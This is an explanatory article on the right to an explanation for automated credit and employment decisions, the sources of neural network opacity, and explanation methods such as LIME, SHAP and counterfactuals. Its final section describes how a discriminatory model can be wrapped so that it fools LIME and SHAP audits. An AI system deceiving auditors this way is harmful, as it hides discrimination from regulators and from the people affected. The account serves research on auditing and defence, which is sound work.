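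In the draft, the authority also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model why it refused someone, which is becoming more tempting as companies build these models into their software. The authority's example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and, when asked to explain, replies that 3 times 3 is 9. This shows why the answer is right, but not how the model produced it. A language model that refused a loan could likewise cite the applicant's debt because debt is a sensible reason to refuse, regardless of what influenced its answer. The authority objects that the model cannot examine its own weights or training.

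In a Finnish case described in the draft, a man whose loan application was automatically rejected asked for the reasons and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He was told how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the Court later suggested for CK. It gave him grounds for complaint that he could hardly have guessed. According to PPC Land, the case started a wider debate about algorithmic discrimination and credit scores.

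The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop at that month's CPDP data protection conference, the authority said it would publish the guidance later in the year. Until then, the passage on opaque models is only a proposal, and even final guidance of this kind does not bind the courts.

### The Uber fine

The same authority has shown that it will punish companies that tell people too little. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber 825 million euros over drivers' accounts that software had blocked between 2018 and 2022. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* calls it the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) traces the case to a complaint by 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the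 Netherlands.

The decision concerns Uber's systems, which temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. According to the authority, the systems also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Its deputy chair said the drivers lost their income from one moment to the next. The authority found that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers and that no human had been involved.

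Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022. Uber said on 21 August that it would appeal, and Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reported the next day that it had done so.

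The fine is therefore not final, and it has little bearing on neural networks, because Uber needed no special technique to explain a rule that removes drivers below a certain rating. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to the investigation. The group is now preparing a class action for compensation.

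### Other laws

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision.

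Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law delayed the Act's duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Because the Article 86 right depends on a system being high-risk, it may be of little practical use before then. The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal was still under negotiation in spring 2026, and PPC Land reports that the Dutch government had warned that some of the package's amendments threatened core principles of data protection.

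Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant automated decisions without one of Article 22's three grounds. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. British courts may take account of the ruling in CK's case, but it does not bind them.

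Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. She might be told "excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. The duty applies whether a person or a program refused her, so it covers many cases that Article 22 misses. But the lender need not tell her how the factor counted against her, or how much debt she would have to pay off to be approved.

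In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible, said in a circular on complex algorithms that a lender cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its model is too complicated to understand. The Court of Justice took the same position three years later. The circular is only guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

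Two states are adding rules that go beyond credit. From January 2027, California will require businesses that use technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as lending and hiring, to explain on request the technology's logic and how they used its output in the person's case. A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to state their principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and let people correct wrong data. The state delayed it, and Colorado's rules are now also due to start in January 2027.

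### Whether people can contest a decision with this

Some legal scholars think the ruling in CK's case gives people too little to contest a decision with. *A Procedural Sedative*, an article on the GDPR's right to an explanation, counts the right among the most important remedies people have against AI, but its title suggests that the right may calm people more than it helps them.

The Finnish loan case shows how this could happen. The man learned about the discrimination because the answer he received mentioned his sex and language. If the lender had instead told him that he would have got the loan with a higher income, that could have been just as true, but he would have thought the problem was his salary. Usually, many different changes would reverse a decision, and a company that can choose which ones to report has an incentive to leave out the embarrassing ones. The Court requires companies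 to make clear which data they used, so an honest lender would have had to mention sex and language somewhere. In that passage, the English text of the judgment refers only to which data the company used, while the press release also refers to how the company used them, which is information that would have helped the man far more.

CK also can't directly check what the company tells her. Her expert's proposal would have let her compare her score with a year of other people's, which might even have revealed a pattern like the one in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example. Under the ruling, other people's data and trade secrets go first to an authority or a judge, who may decide that she can't see them. This sensibly protects the other customers, but it leaves it largely to officials to detect false explanations and discrimination against whole groups. Officials can demand all the information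 they need, but they have to know that there is something to look for.

Under the right to an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK how it used her data, but it does not have to justify that use by showing that, say, her address is a good or fair reason to doubt that she will pay her phone bill. Vredenburgh's job applicant, whom an employer rejected over her credit score, is in the same position. CK could argue that the processing was unlawful or discriminatory, but she would have to make that case herself.

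Many people don't know that they can contest a decision. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. CK knew her rights and had a lawyer, but more than five years after she won a final judgment in October 2019, the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to tell her.

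## What makes a neural network opaque

CK could not find out how Dun & Bradstreet had scored her, but the company may have known. A system is opaque to anyone who cannot account for its outputs, so it can be opaque to one person and clear to another. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell separates three obstacles. A company may keep its model secret, the person looking at it may lack the training to read it, or the model may work in a way that people cannot follow even with full access and the relevant training.

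Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that only the last obstacle has much to do with machine learning. Companies kept secrets long before neural networks existed. Many scoring companies serve other businesses, so consumers often don't know that the scores exist. A lender could keep even the loan network's nine constants secret. Disclosure would solve that problem, and an adviser could read the formula or computer program for an applicant who can't.

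Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Suppose a lender's model reads 3,000 transactions for each applicant. A late rent payment lowers the score unless wages arrived in the same week, but it still lowers the score if those wages came from a new employer, and there are thousands more such exceptions. An expert who could see every weight could have a computer calculate any score, but she couldn't keep enough of the rules in mind to predict a score herself.

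A rule is nonintuitive if people can state it but can't make sense of it. Suppose the lender takes two points off the score of anyone who buys most of her groceries on a Thursday, because such people defaulted more often in its records. An applicant could learn this rule in seconds, work out its effect on her score and start shopping on Fridays. But neither she nor the lender could say what Thursdays have to do with repaying a loan, so they couldn't judge whether the rule is reasonable or based on a coincidence in the records.

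A good summary of its rules would make the first lender's model easier to understand, but it wouldn't help people make sense of the Thursday rule, which is already as simple as it can be. Selbst and Barocas argue that for this people need to know how the lender developed and checked the rule. They doubt that allowing only rules based on causes would help much, since the causes of human behaviour (sleep, mood, food) can be just as strange. A model can also have both problems, so the expert who worked through thousands of exceptions might then find a rule as puzzling as the Thursday one.

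Both the laws on explanation and the technical methods for it deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas list four things that make a model hard to work through in one's head: its output does not change in proportion to an input, switches between rising and falling as an input increases, jumps suddenly, or depends on many factors. The Dutch authority's scale uses similar criteria. But a list like this leaves open whether any one of these properties would make a model opaque by itself.

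### Adding one property to a simple model

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, proposes a test that starts from five common properties of neural networks, each of which someone has blamed for their opacity. The networks have very many weights. They compute with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no conditions. They are non-linear, so their output is more than a weighted sum of the inputs. Their weights have no defined meaning. Training adjusts the weights step by step, using small batches of cases in random order.

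Taking one property away from a network would not show whether it was to blame, because another might keep the network opaque. Søgaard compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences won't make it easy. He therefore takes a small model that people can follow, adds one property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. (This is a thought experiment, so the verdicts are his own judgements and not measurements of what readers understood.)

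He starts with a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes counts how often each fact about past cases occurred with each outcome, then combines those frequencies as if the facts were independent.

Søgaard applies the test to two kinds of opacity. Experts may be unable to say why a network's output follows from its input, which he calls inference-opacity, or how its weights followed from the training data, which he calls training-opacity. These correspond to two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis: by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

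| Property added to a simple model | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Large size | Yes | No |
| Continuous quantities | No | No |
| Non-linearity | No | No |
| Weights without defined meaning | No | No |
| Step-by-step training | No | Yes, if the order of cases can affect the result |

The starting models show that two of the properties in these rows are not enough to make a model opaque. Naive Bayes calculates with continuous probabilities and a decision tree is non-linear, yet people can follow small versions of both. Søgaard also compares ReLU to a simple tax system, where a new rate applies above a threshold. The loan network has two ReLU units, and its rule can be stated in a couple of sentences.

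He argues that weights without defined meaning do not make a network opaque, because a hidden unit just combines other quantities, much as someone might multiply volume by density and call the result mass. A small decision tree that used mass would still be easy to follow. Step-by-step training cannot affect how hard the finished network is to follow either. The random values from which training starts could, by a remote chance, be identical to the weights of a trained network, and two identical networks must be equally opaque however they were produced.

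Size makes a model opaque in a different way. If a 50-word film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, people can understand that the four outweighed the two. If reviews are so long that thousands of words count, nobody can keep them all in mind, and for many problems a short list of words would not be enough. A decision tree with millions of branches is just as hard to follow. But size does not make Naive Bayes training-opaque, because even with a billion weights, anyone can work out a single weight by counting cases.

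Søgaard attributes training-opacity to step-by-step training. Each case changes the weights by an amount that depends on how earlier cases changed them, and developers usually keep no record of the random order of the cases. Even a network with two weights would have this problem. Step-by-step training causes it only if the order affects the result. ID5R, a method of building decision trees, also takes in cases one at a time, but it builds the same tree whatever their order. In a footnote, Søgaard traces the training-opacity of a clustering method to its random starting point, so the order of cases cannot be the only source.

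### How much depends on size

When a network has only a few inputs, size makes it inference-opaque only in combination with non-linearity. Suppose a network has 330 million weights, but its only inputs are income and debt, and its units have no ReLU or other non-linearity. It computes a single weighted sum, so an expert could reduce it to two weights and a constant and explain every decision. If it had ReLU units, she could no longer do this. A weighted sum of thousands of inputs stays long however she rearranges it, so Søgaard's conclusion does hold for his film reviews.

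Non-linearity can also make quite a small network hard to explain. Let x be an applicant's income as a fraction of 100,000 euros. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The result rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 50,000 euros, then falls back to 0 at 100,000. Repeating the calculation nine more times, each time on the previous result, gives a final number that rises and falls 512 times over this range of incomes. A lender that approves everyone whose final number is at least 0.5 would refuse an applicant who earns 40,000 euros, accept one who earns 40,100 and refuse one who earns 40,200.

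This network has only 20 hidden units, so a person could calculate any of its decisions by hand. Whether it is opaque depends on what counts as explaining why an output follows. The best reason anyone could give the applicant with 40,200 euros would be ten rounds of arithmetic. An expert could describe the regular pattern, but she could give no such description if training had produced as many bends in irregular places.

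Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties might cause opacity together, even if most of them don't do so alone. He replies that some networks lack one or more of the properties, and that people usually call certain forests of decision trees transparent even though these forests are large, use quantities without defined meaning and learn step by step. He has also found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, but he admits that he can't prove that size is the only cause.

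Two networks of the same size can differ in opacity because of what they do with their weights, as the network without ReLU shows. The length of the shortest accurate description of what a network does might be a better measure of opacity than its number of weights. In line with this idea, Søgaard suggests summarising a network with a smaller model that imitates it, and accepting that a shorter summary will be less faithful. Researchers have removed 19 out of every 20 weights from some networks with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 of each million, which is far from a short description.

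### When no single unit stands for anything

Søgaard's conclusion about meaning has a similar weakness, because trained networks rarely combine quantities as neatly as someone who multiplies volume by density. They often use distributed representations, in which the network stores an internal feature, such as excess debt, as a pattern across several units, and each unit takes part in several patterns.

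The refused applicant has a surplus of 1 and an excess debt of 2. Suppose the loan network has one more layer of two units, which don't use ReLU and can therefore give negative numbers:

unit A = 0.6 × surplus + 0.8 × excess debt

unit B = 0.8 × surplus − 0.6 × excess debt

For her, unit A gives 2.2 and unit B gives −0.4. If the output weights are −1 for A and 2 for B, her score is −2.2 − 0.8 = −3, as before. An auditor who looked at either unit alone would find neither her surplus nor her excess debt. If he knew the patterns, he could recover her surplus as 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B = 1 and her excess debt as 0.8 × A − 0.6 × B = 2.

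This works because the patterns for surplus, (0.6, 0.8), and excess debt, (0.8, −0.6), are at right angles when drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, so a change in one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. No third arrow on the sheet can be at right angles to both. To store three features in two units, a network therefore has to use patterns that interfere with one another. Storing more features than there are units is called superposition. Søgaard mentions in a footnote that some researchers think networks encode concepts this way, and cites *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

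Suppose two units have to store three facts about a bank customer: whether she gambles, whether her wages are irregular and whether she has just moved house. The network can space three arrows of equal length evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart. Gambling is (1, 0), irregular wages are (−0.5, 0.87) and moving house is (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a customer by adding up the arrows that apply to her. To read a fact back, it measures how far the total reaches along that fact's arrow, and ReLU turns any negative reading into 0. The results depend on how many facts apply:

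- If the customer only gambles, the total is (1, 0). The readings are 1 for gambling and −0.5 for each of the others, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network gets her exactly right.
- If she gambles and has irregular wages, the total is (0.5, 0.87). Both facts read 0.5, so the network picks out the right ones but at half strength.
- If all three facts apply, the arrows cancel out and the total is (0, 0). The network cannot tell her from a customer to whom none of them applies.

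Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together. A network can store more of them this way, but it will make occasional errors. If Nubank's model uses superposition, its 1,024 numbers for each customer could hold far more than 1,024 features, and no single number would stand for any of them.

Søgaard is right that undefined meaning is not enough to make a small model opaque, because an expert who knew the three arrows could easily read the small example. In a large network, the expert would first have to find the arrows without knowing how many there were, though researchers have developed methods for this. If every unit in a network of the same size stood for a named factor, the expert could report that excess debt was high without following all the weights. Undefined meanings therefore make a large network harder to explain than its size alone would.

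In 2018 Selbst and Barocas thought that learned features with no obvious meaning were less of a concern in credit, because experts had usually designed the factors in credit models by hand. That is still true at many lenders, but no longer at Nubank.

### Why training is hard to understand

Søgaard compares asking how a network got its weights to asking how someone came to be the person she is. Most of the events that shaped a person are lost, but developers could record a network's starting values and every training case in order, then replay its training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that such full access would not be enough. Researchers who have the program, the settings and the data have a complete description of the training process, but they often still can't predict even roughly how it will go. Stein and Raidl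 trace this to three features that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and dependence on context.

Their example of sensitivity to starting conditions is a formula from population biology. If population size is measured as a fraction of the maximum, the size of the next generation is 4 × current size × (1 − current size). A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.53 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at almost 1.

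According to Stein and Raidl, the exact starting weights of a neural network matter less than the method for choosing them. A unit may start in a range where changes to its weights hardly affect its output. Suppose the lender began training the loan network with an excess-debt unit that subtracted 20 from the debt instead of 1. The unit would output 0 for everyone who owed less than 200,000 euros. If no past borrower had owed more, small changes to its weights would not affect the error, so training would leave the unit unchanged.

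Stein and Raidl cite a 2010 study in which Glorot and Bengio found that the method used to set a network's initial weights could change its error rate by up to 12 percentage points. In a 2015 study by He and colleagues, a network learned successfully with one such method and failed to learn at all with another. Within each study, the methods drew random weights from the same type of distribution and differed only in its settings. Stein and Raidl call this difference small but concede that the description is debatable. But He and colleagues derived the successful method mathematically, which suggests that researchers can learn to control at least some of this sensitivity.

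Feedback arises because the change training makes to each weight depends on the current values of all the others. In the loan network's training step, reducing the weight on debt from 1 to 0.9 would have raised the borrower's score by 0.6. If a previous case had already moved the output weight on excess debt from −2 to −1, the same reduction would have raised the score by only 0.3.

Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be one reason researchers have no workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop, so they have to run experiments and generalise from them. The experiments are often biased towards the result the researchers hope for, and others have been unable to reproduce some of the findings.

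The context of training is the data and the order in which the network receives them. In a 2009 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to recognise simple shapes, such as squares and circles, before more varied rectangles and ellipses. The timing of the switch affected how well it later classified new shapes. In 2017 Koh and Liang changed a single training image in a way that people couldn't see, and the trained network reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. They had calculated that change deliberately, so ordinary errors in data may not have such large effects. Still, the result shows that a lender could not tell which past loans most affect a network's decisions just by looking through its records.

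Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing these three features would fundamentally change how networks learn. They suspect that trying to reduce opacity, other than by building readable models from the start, "might be a pipe dream". Their evidence supports these claims much better for training than for finished networks. Anyone can read the loan network's rule however it was trained, and the refused applicant needs only the finished network to find out what she could change. Determining whether either kind of opacity could be permanent requires a separate argument.

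Training-opacity matters more to someone who has to repair a network. The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example would want to know which past loans had led its algorithm to reject black applicants. Some methods try to trace a decision to particular training cases, but Søgaard considers them generally unreliable. If developers train two networks on the same data in the same order, but from different random starts, different cases will influence each network. The bank could still change its data, train the network again and test the result without knowing exactly how the first network had gone wrong.

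### What the data might still reveal

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the company could find out the reasons for a decision but the affected person can't, standard when the company's own analysts don't know them either, and deep when even an analyst with perfect knowledge of today's methods could not remove it. An example of deep opacity is a lender that understands both its network and its training but still doesn't know what its data could reveal about a customer.

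Suppose a bank deletes the names from its customers' transaction histories and gives the histories to researchers. A customer asks whether anyone could identify her, or work out from her purchases that she is ill. Even if the bank tries every method it knows, it can't rule out that someone will invent a better one or combine the histories with other data. One rare detail, such as an unusual nationality, may be enough to identify her. Müller notes that organisations have released many databases they considered safe, and someone later found a way to identify the people in them. He concludes that such customers cannot give properly informed consent, and that the bank cannot guarantee their anonymity.

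Deep opacity therefore has more to do with privacy than with why a loan was refused. A lender could train the loan network, whose rule anyone can follow, on records that reveal far more about its customers than the lender realises, while a network that no one can explain might have learned from harmless data.

Müller also describes a partial solution, differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or to published results. The noise puts a mathematical limit on what any method, including a future one, can recover about one person. In a survey, for example, each person might secretly toss a coin, answer truthfully if it lands heads and answer at random if it lands tails. Nobody could be sure that a particular answer was true, but with enough answers the overall statistics would still be accurate. The bank could protect its customers this way when it shares data with researchers. This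 would be much harder when deciding on a single loan, because the bank needs to know what that applicant really earns and owes.

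## Explanations calculated after the decision

A lender that cannot follow how its neural network scores applicants can still run it on altered files and see how the score changes. Many programs that explain trained models work this way. Computer scientists call such explanations post hoc, or after-the-fact, because a separate method produces them once the model is trained.

Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, point out that someone refused a loan would want to know which factor held her back and what she would have to change to be approved. Two families of methods are meant to answer these questions. Feature attribution gives each input factor a share of the output, and a counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

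### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a feature attribution method called LIME on this idea. For the refused applicant, whose income is 4 and whose debt is 3, it would work roughly like this:

1. Make many copies of her file, with random changes to the income and the debt.
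2. Run every copy through the network and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from her real file.
4. Find the weighted sum of income and debt that best matches the recorded scores, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight of that copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty hardly matters with two factors, but with hundreds it keeps the explanation down to a short list.

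Four copies are enough to show the calculation. If the applicant's debt stays at 3, incomes of 3.5 and 4.5 give scores of −3.5 and −2.5. If her income stays at 4, debts of 2.5 and 3.5 give scores of −1.5 and −4.5. Each unit of income adds one point and each unit of debt subtracts three, so the fitted model is income − 3 × debt + 2. This is exactly the rule the network applies to applicants like her, so she learns that each 10,000 euros of debt lowers her score by three points.

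Now suppose the copies differ from her file by 3 instead of 0.5. Incomes of 1 and 7 give scores of −4 and 0, while debts of 0 and 6 give 4 and −10. In the best fit, a unit of income now adds 0.67 points and a unit of debt subtracts 2.33. Some of these copies have no surplus or no excess debt, so the network scores them by different rules, and LIME averages over all the copies. These figures are wrong for small changes to her own file, but whoever runs LIME has to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be.

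Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. They consider the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

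LIME can expose a bad model. For text, it deletes words instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME attributed one decision to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a quirk of its data that the accuracy figure did not show.

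### Dividing the score among the factors

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows Lloyd Shapley's method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the score of a reference case, called the baseline, and divides it among the applicant's input factors.

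Suppose the baseline is an approved customer with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, whose score is 4. The refused applicant scored −3, which is seven points lower. To divide up the seven points, SHAP turns the customer's file into the applicant's one factor at a time:

- Changing the income first, from 5 to 4, lowers the score from 4 to 3. Changing the debt from 1 to 3 then lowers it from 3 to −3. The shares are −1 for income and −6 for debt.
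- Changing the debt first lowers the score from 4 to −2. Changing the income then lowers it from −2 to −3. The shares are again −1 and −6.

A factor's effect can depend on the order in which the factors are changed. If the baseline has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, its score is 1. Changing the income first adds two points, and changing the debt then subtracts six. Changing the debt first subtracts five, because someone with an income of 2 has a surplus of one point to lose. Changing the income then adds one. The Shapley value of a factor is its average effect over all possible orders, so income gets +1.5 and debt gets −5.5.

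The general formula for the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group S of factors that does not contain i, including the empty group. The group has |S| factors, and v(S) is the score when those factors have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two factors.

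Lundberg and Lee show that, once someone has decided how to treat absent factors, Shapley values are the only shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole difference, an absent factor must get nothing, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more. But these conditions don't determine the baseline, and the shares depend heavily on it:

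| Baseline | Baseline's score | Share for income | Share for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 5, debt 1 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| Income 2, debt 3 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Income 2, debt 1 | 1 | +1.5 | −5.5 |

All three rows are correct. The refused applicant learns from the first that debt accounts for most of the gap between her and a customer who got the loan. She learns from the second that her income put her one point ahead of someone who earned less and owed the same. Debt gets 0 in that row only because both people owe 30,000 euros. A lender that showed her the second row without naming the baseline would be telling the truth, but she might conclude that her debt had not mattered.

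SHAP usually averages over many baseline customers. If the lender used only the first two in the table, the program would report an income share of 0, the average of −1 and +1, and a debt share of −3. Yet an extra 10,000 euros of income would raise her score by one point.

SHAP can fill in the factors it treats as absent in two ways. Suppose each file also lists the person's credit cards, which the network ignores. The first way uses the values of customers who resemble the applicant in the known factors. Customers with many cards tend to owe more, so the cards would get a negative share even though they have no effect on the score. The second way uses the values of customers in general. The cards then get a share of zero, but the network has to score combinations of values that could hardly occur in a real person. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and approximate it in the second.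 According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the first is difficult to estimate, so SHAP programs use the second by default.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation when there are many factors, because even 30 factors form over a billion groups. SHAP programs therefore run the network on a sample of groups. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's fitting procedure gives Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in a particular way, and that this takes fewer runs than estimating each share separately.

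### Searching for a different decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people the smallest change to their data that would have produced the result they wanted. The paper argues that this can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain the model's internal logic. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in CK's case.

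Training a network keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data. If x is the applicant's file and y′ is the score she needs, the search looks for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered file is from the real one. In practice, a program starts with a small λ, finds the best altered file, and repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

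Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the factors, after dividing each by a measure of how much that factor typically varies between people (the median absolute deviation). Suppose that this measure is 1 for both income and debt, and that the refused applicant needs a score of 2. With λ at 0.1, the best file has a debt of 1.89 and a score of 0.33. With λ at 1, the debt falls to 1.39 and the score rises to 1.83. With λ at 10, they are 1.34 and 1.98. The debt is approaching 4/3, or about 1.33, and a direct calculation confirms that this gives her the loan:

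ReLU(4 − 1.33) − 2 × ReLU(1.33 − 1) = 2.67 − 0.67 = 2

If the search may change only her income, it ends at 9, where the score is (9 − 3) − 2 × (3 − 1) = 2. The search has found two of the ways she could get a loan, a debt of about 13,300 euros or an income of 90,000 euros, without anyone having to work them out from the formula.

Which of the two changes is closer depends on how the program measures distance. If incomes and debts typically vary by the same amount, the change in debt is much smaller, at 1.67 against 5 for income. If incomes typically vary by 2 and debts by only 0.5, the distances become 3.33 for debt and 2.5 for income, so earning more is the closer change. If the program added up squared changes instead, with equal variation, the closest option would be an income of 4.5 and a debt of 1.5. Wachter and colleagues prefer their measure partly because it tends to change only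 a few factors, which makes the result easier to explain. Like Vaassen, they think several options often serve people better than the closest one alone.

Researchers tested the counterfactual method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a poor measure of the distance between real and counterfactual students, the method produced nonsense, such as a student whose race was 0.3 on a scale where white was 0 and black was 1. After they fixed this, the counterfactual for one black student was that she would have had an average predicted grade if she had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

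This showed that the network was using race. The white students' counterfactuals mentioned only their exam scores, although the same network had graded those students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race out is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

For images, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. (For the refused applicant, the gradient is 1 for income and −3 for debt.) A doctor might find a map convincing because it highlights a suspicious area of a scan, but a program that only traced the outlines in the scan might highlight the same area without using the network at all.

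Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change a great deal. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained networks to memorise the wrong labels with over 95 per cent accuracy, and compared their maps with those of properly trained networks. If a network trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

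Gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

The results for Integrated Gradients, which is similar to SHAP, were mixed. In the map for an image of a bird, the bird was still visible after several of the network's layers were randomized, but the map no longer showed which pixels counted for the network's answer and which counted against it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that judging maps by eye can be misleading.

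Later work has questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map looked different from a random network's. The original images often had only one object to highlight, which may partly explain why the maps stayed the same. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Binder and colleagues, who found that maps can keep a deceptively high similarity score because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation.

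The choice of similarity score matters too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a new method called SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of an image network. The maps from before and after randomisation scored 0.99 or higher on two similarity measures, where 1 means no change, but about 0.5 on a third. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical imaging model that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the map scored 0.96 on one similarity measure, but the tenth of the image it ranked highest overlapped with the original top tenth no more than chance would predict. The 0.96 score alone would suggest that the map does not depend on the model, which is the opposite of what the overlap alone would suggest.

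The tests are therefore better at raising doubts about whether a method is faithful than at settling the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can also pass the tests and still be useless for the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons, a standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends using a randomised copy of a trained network as a control and comparing explanations of the two. A lender could run this check at little expense before sending out any explanations.

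### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how a dishonest lender could deceive a regulator who uses these methods to look for discrimination.

LIME and SHAP both explain a model's decisions by running it on altered files, which often look artificial. One might describe a 22-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years. Slack and colleagues trained a program to tell real files from altered ones, then used it to send files that looked real to a discriminatory model and files that looked altered to a harmless one. The explanations from LIME and SHAP are then based almost entirely on the harmless model's behaviour.

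They tried this on data about criminal defendants, American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden models based their decisions only on race or, for the loans, only on sex. LIME and SHAP still generally produced innocent-looking explanations. Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one that *SHLIME* (2025) proposes.

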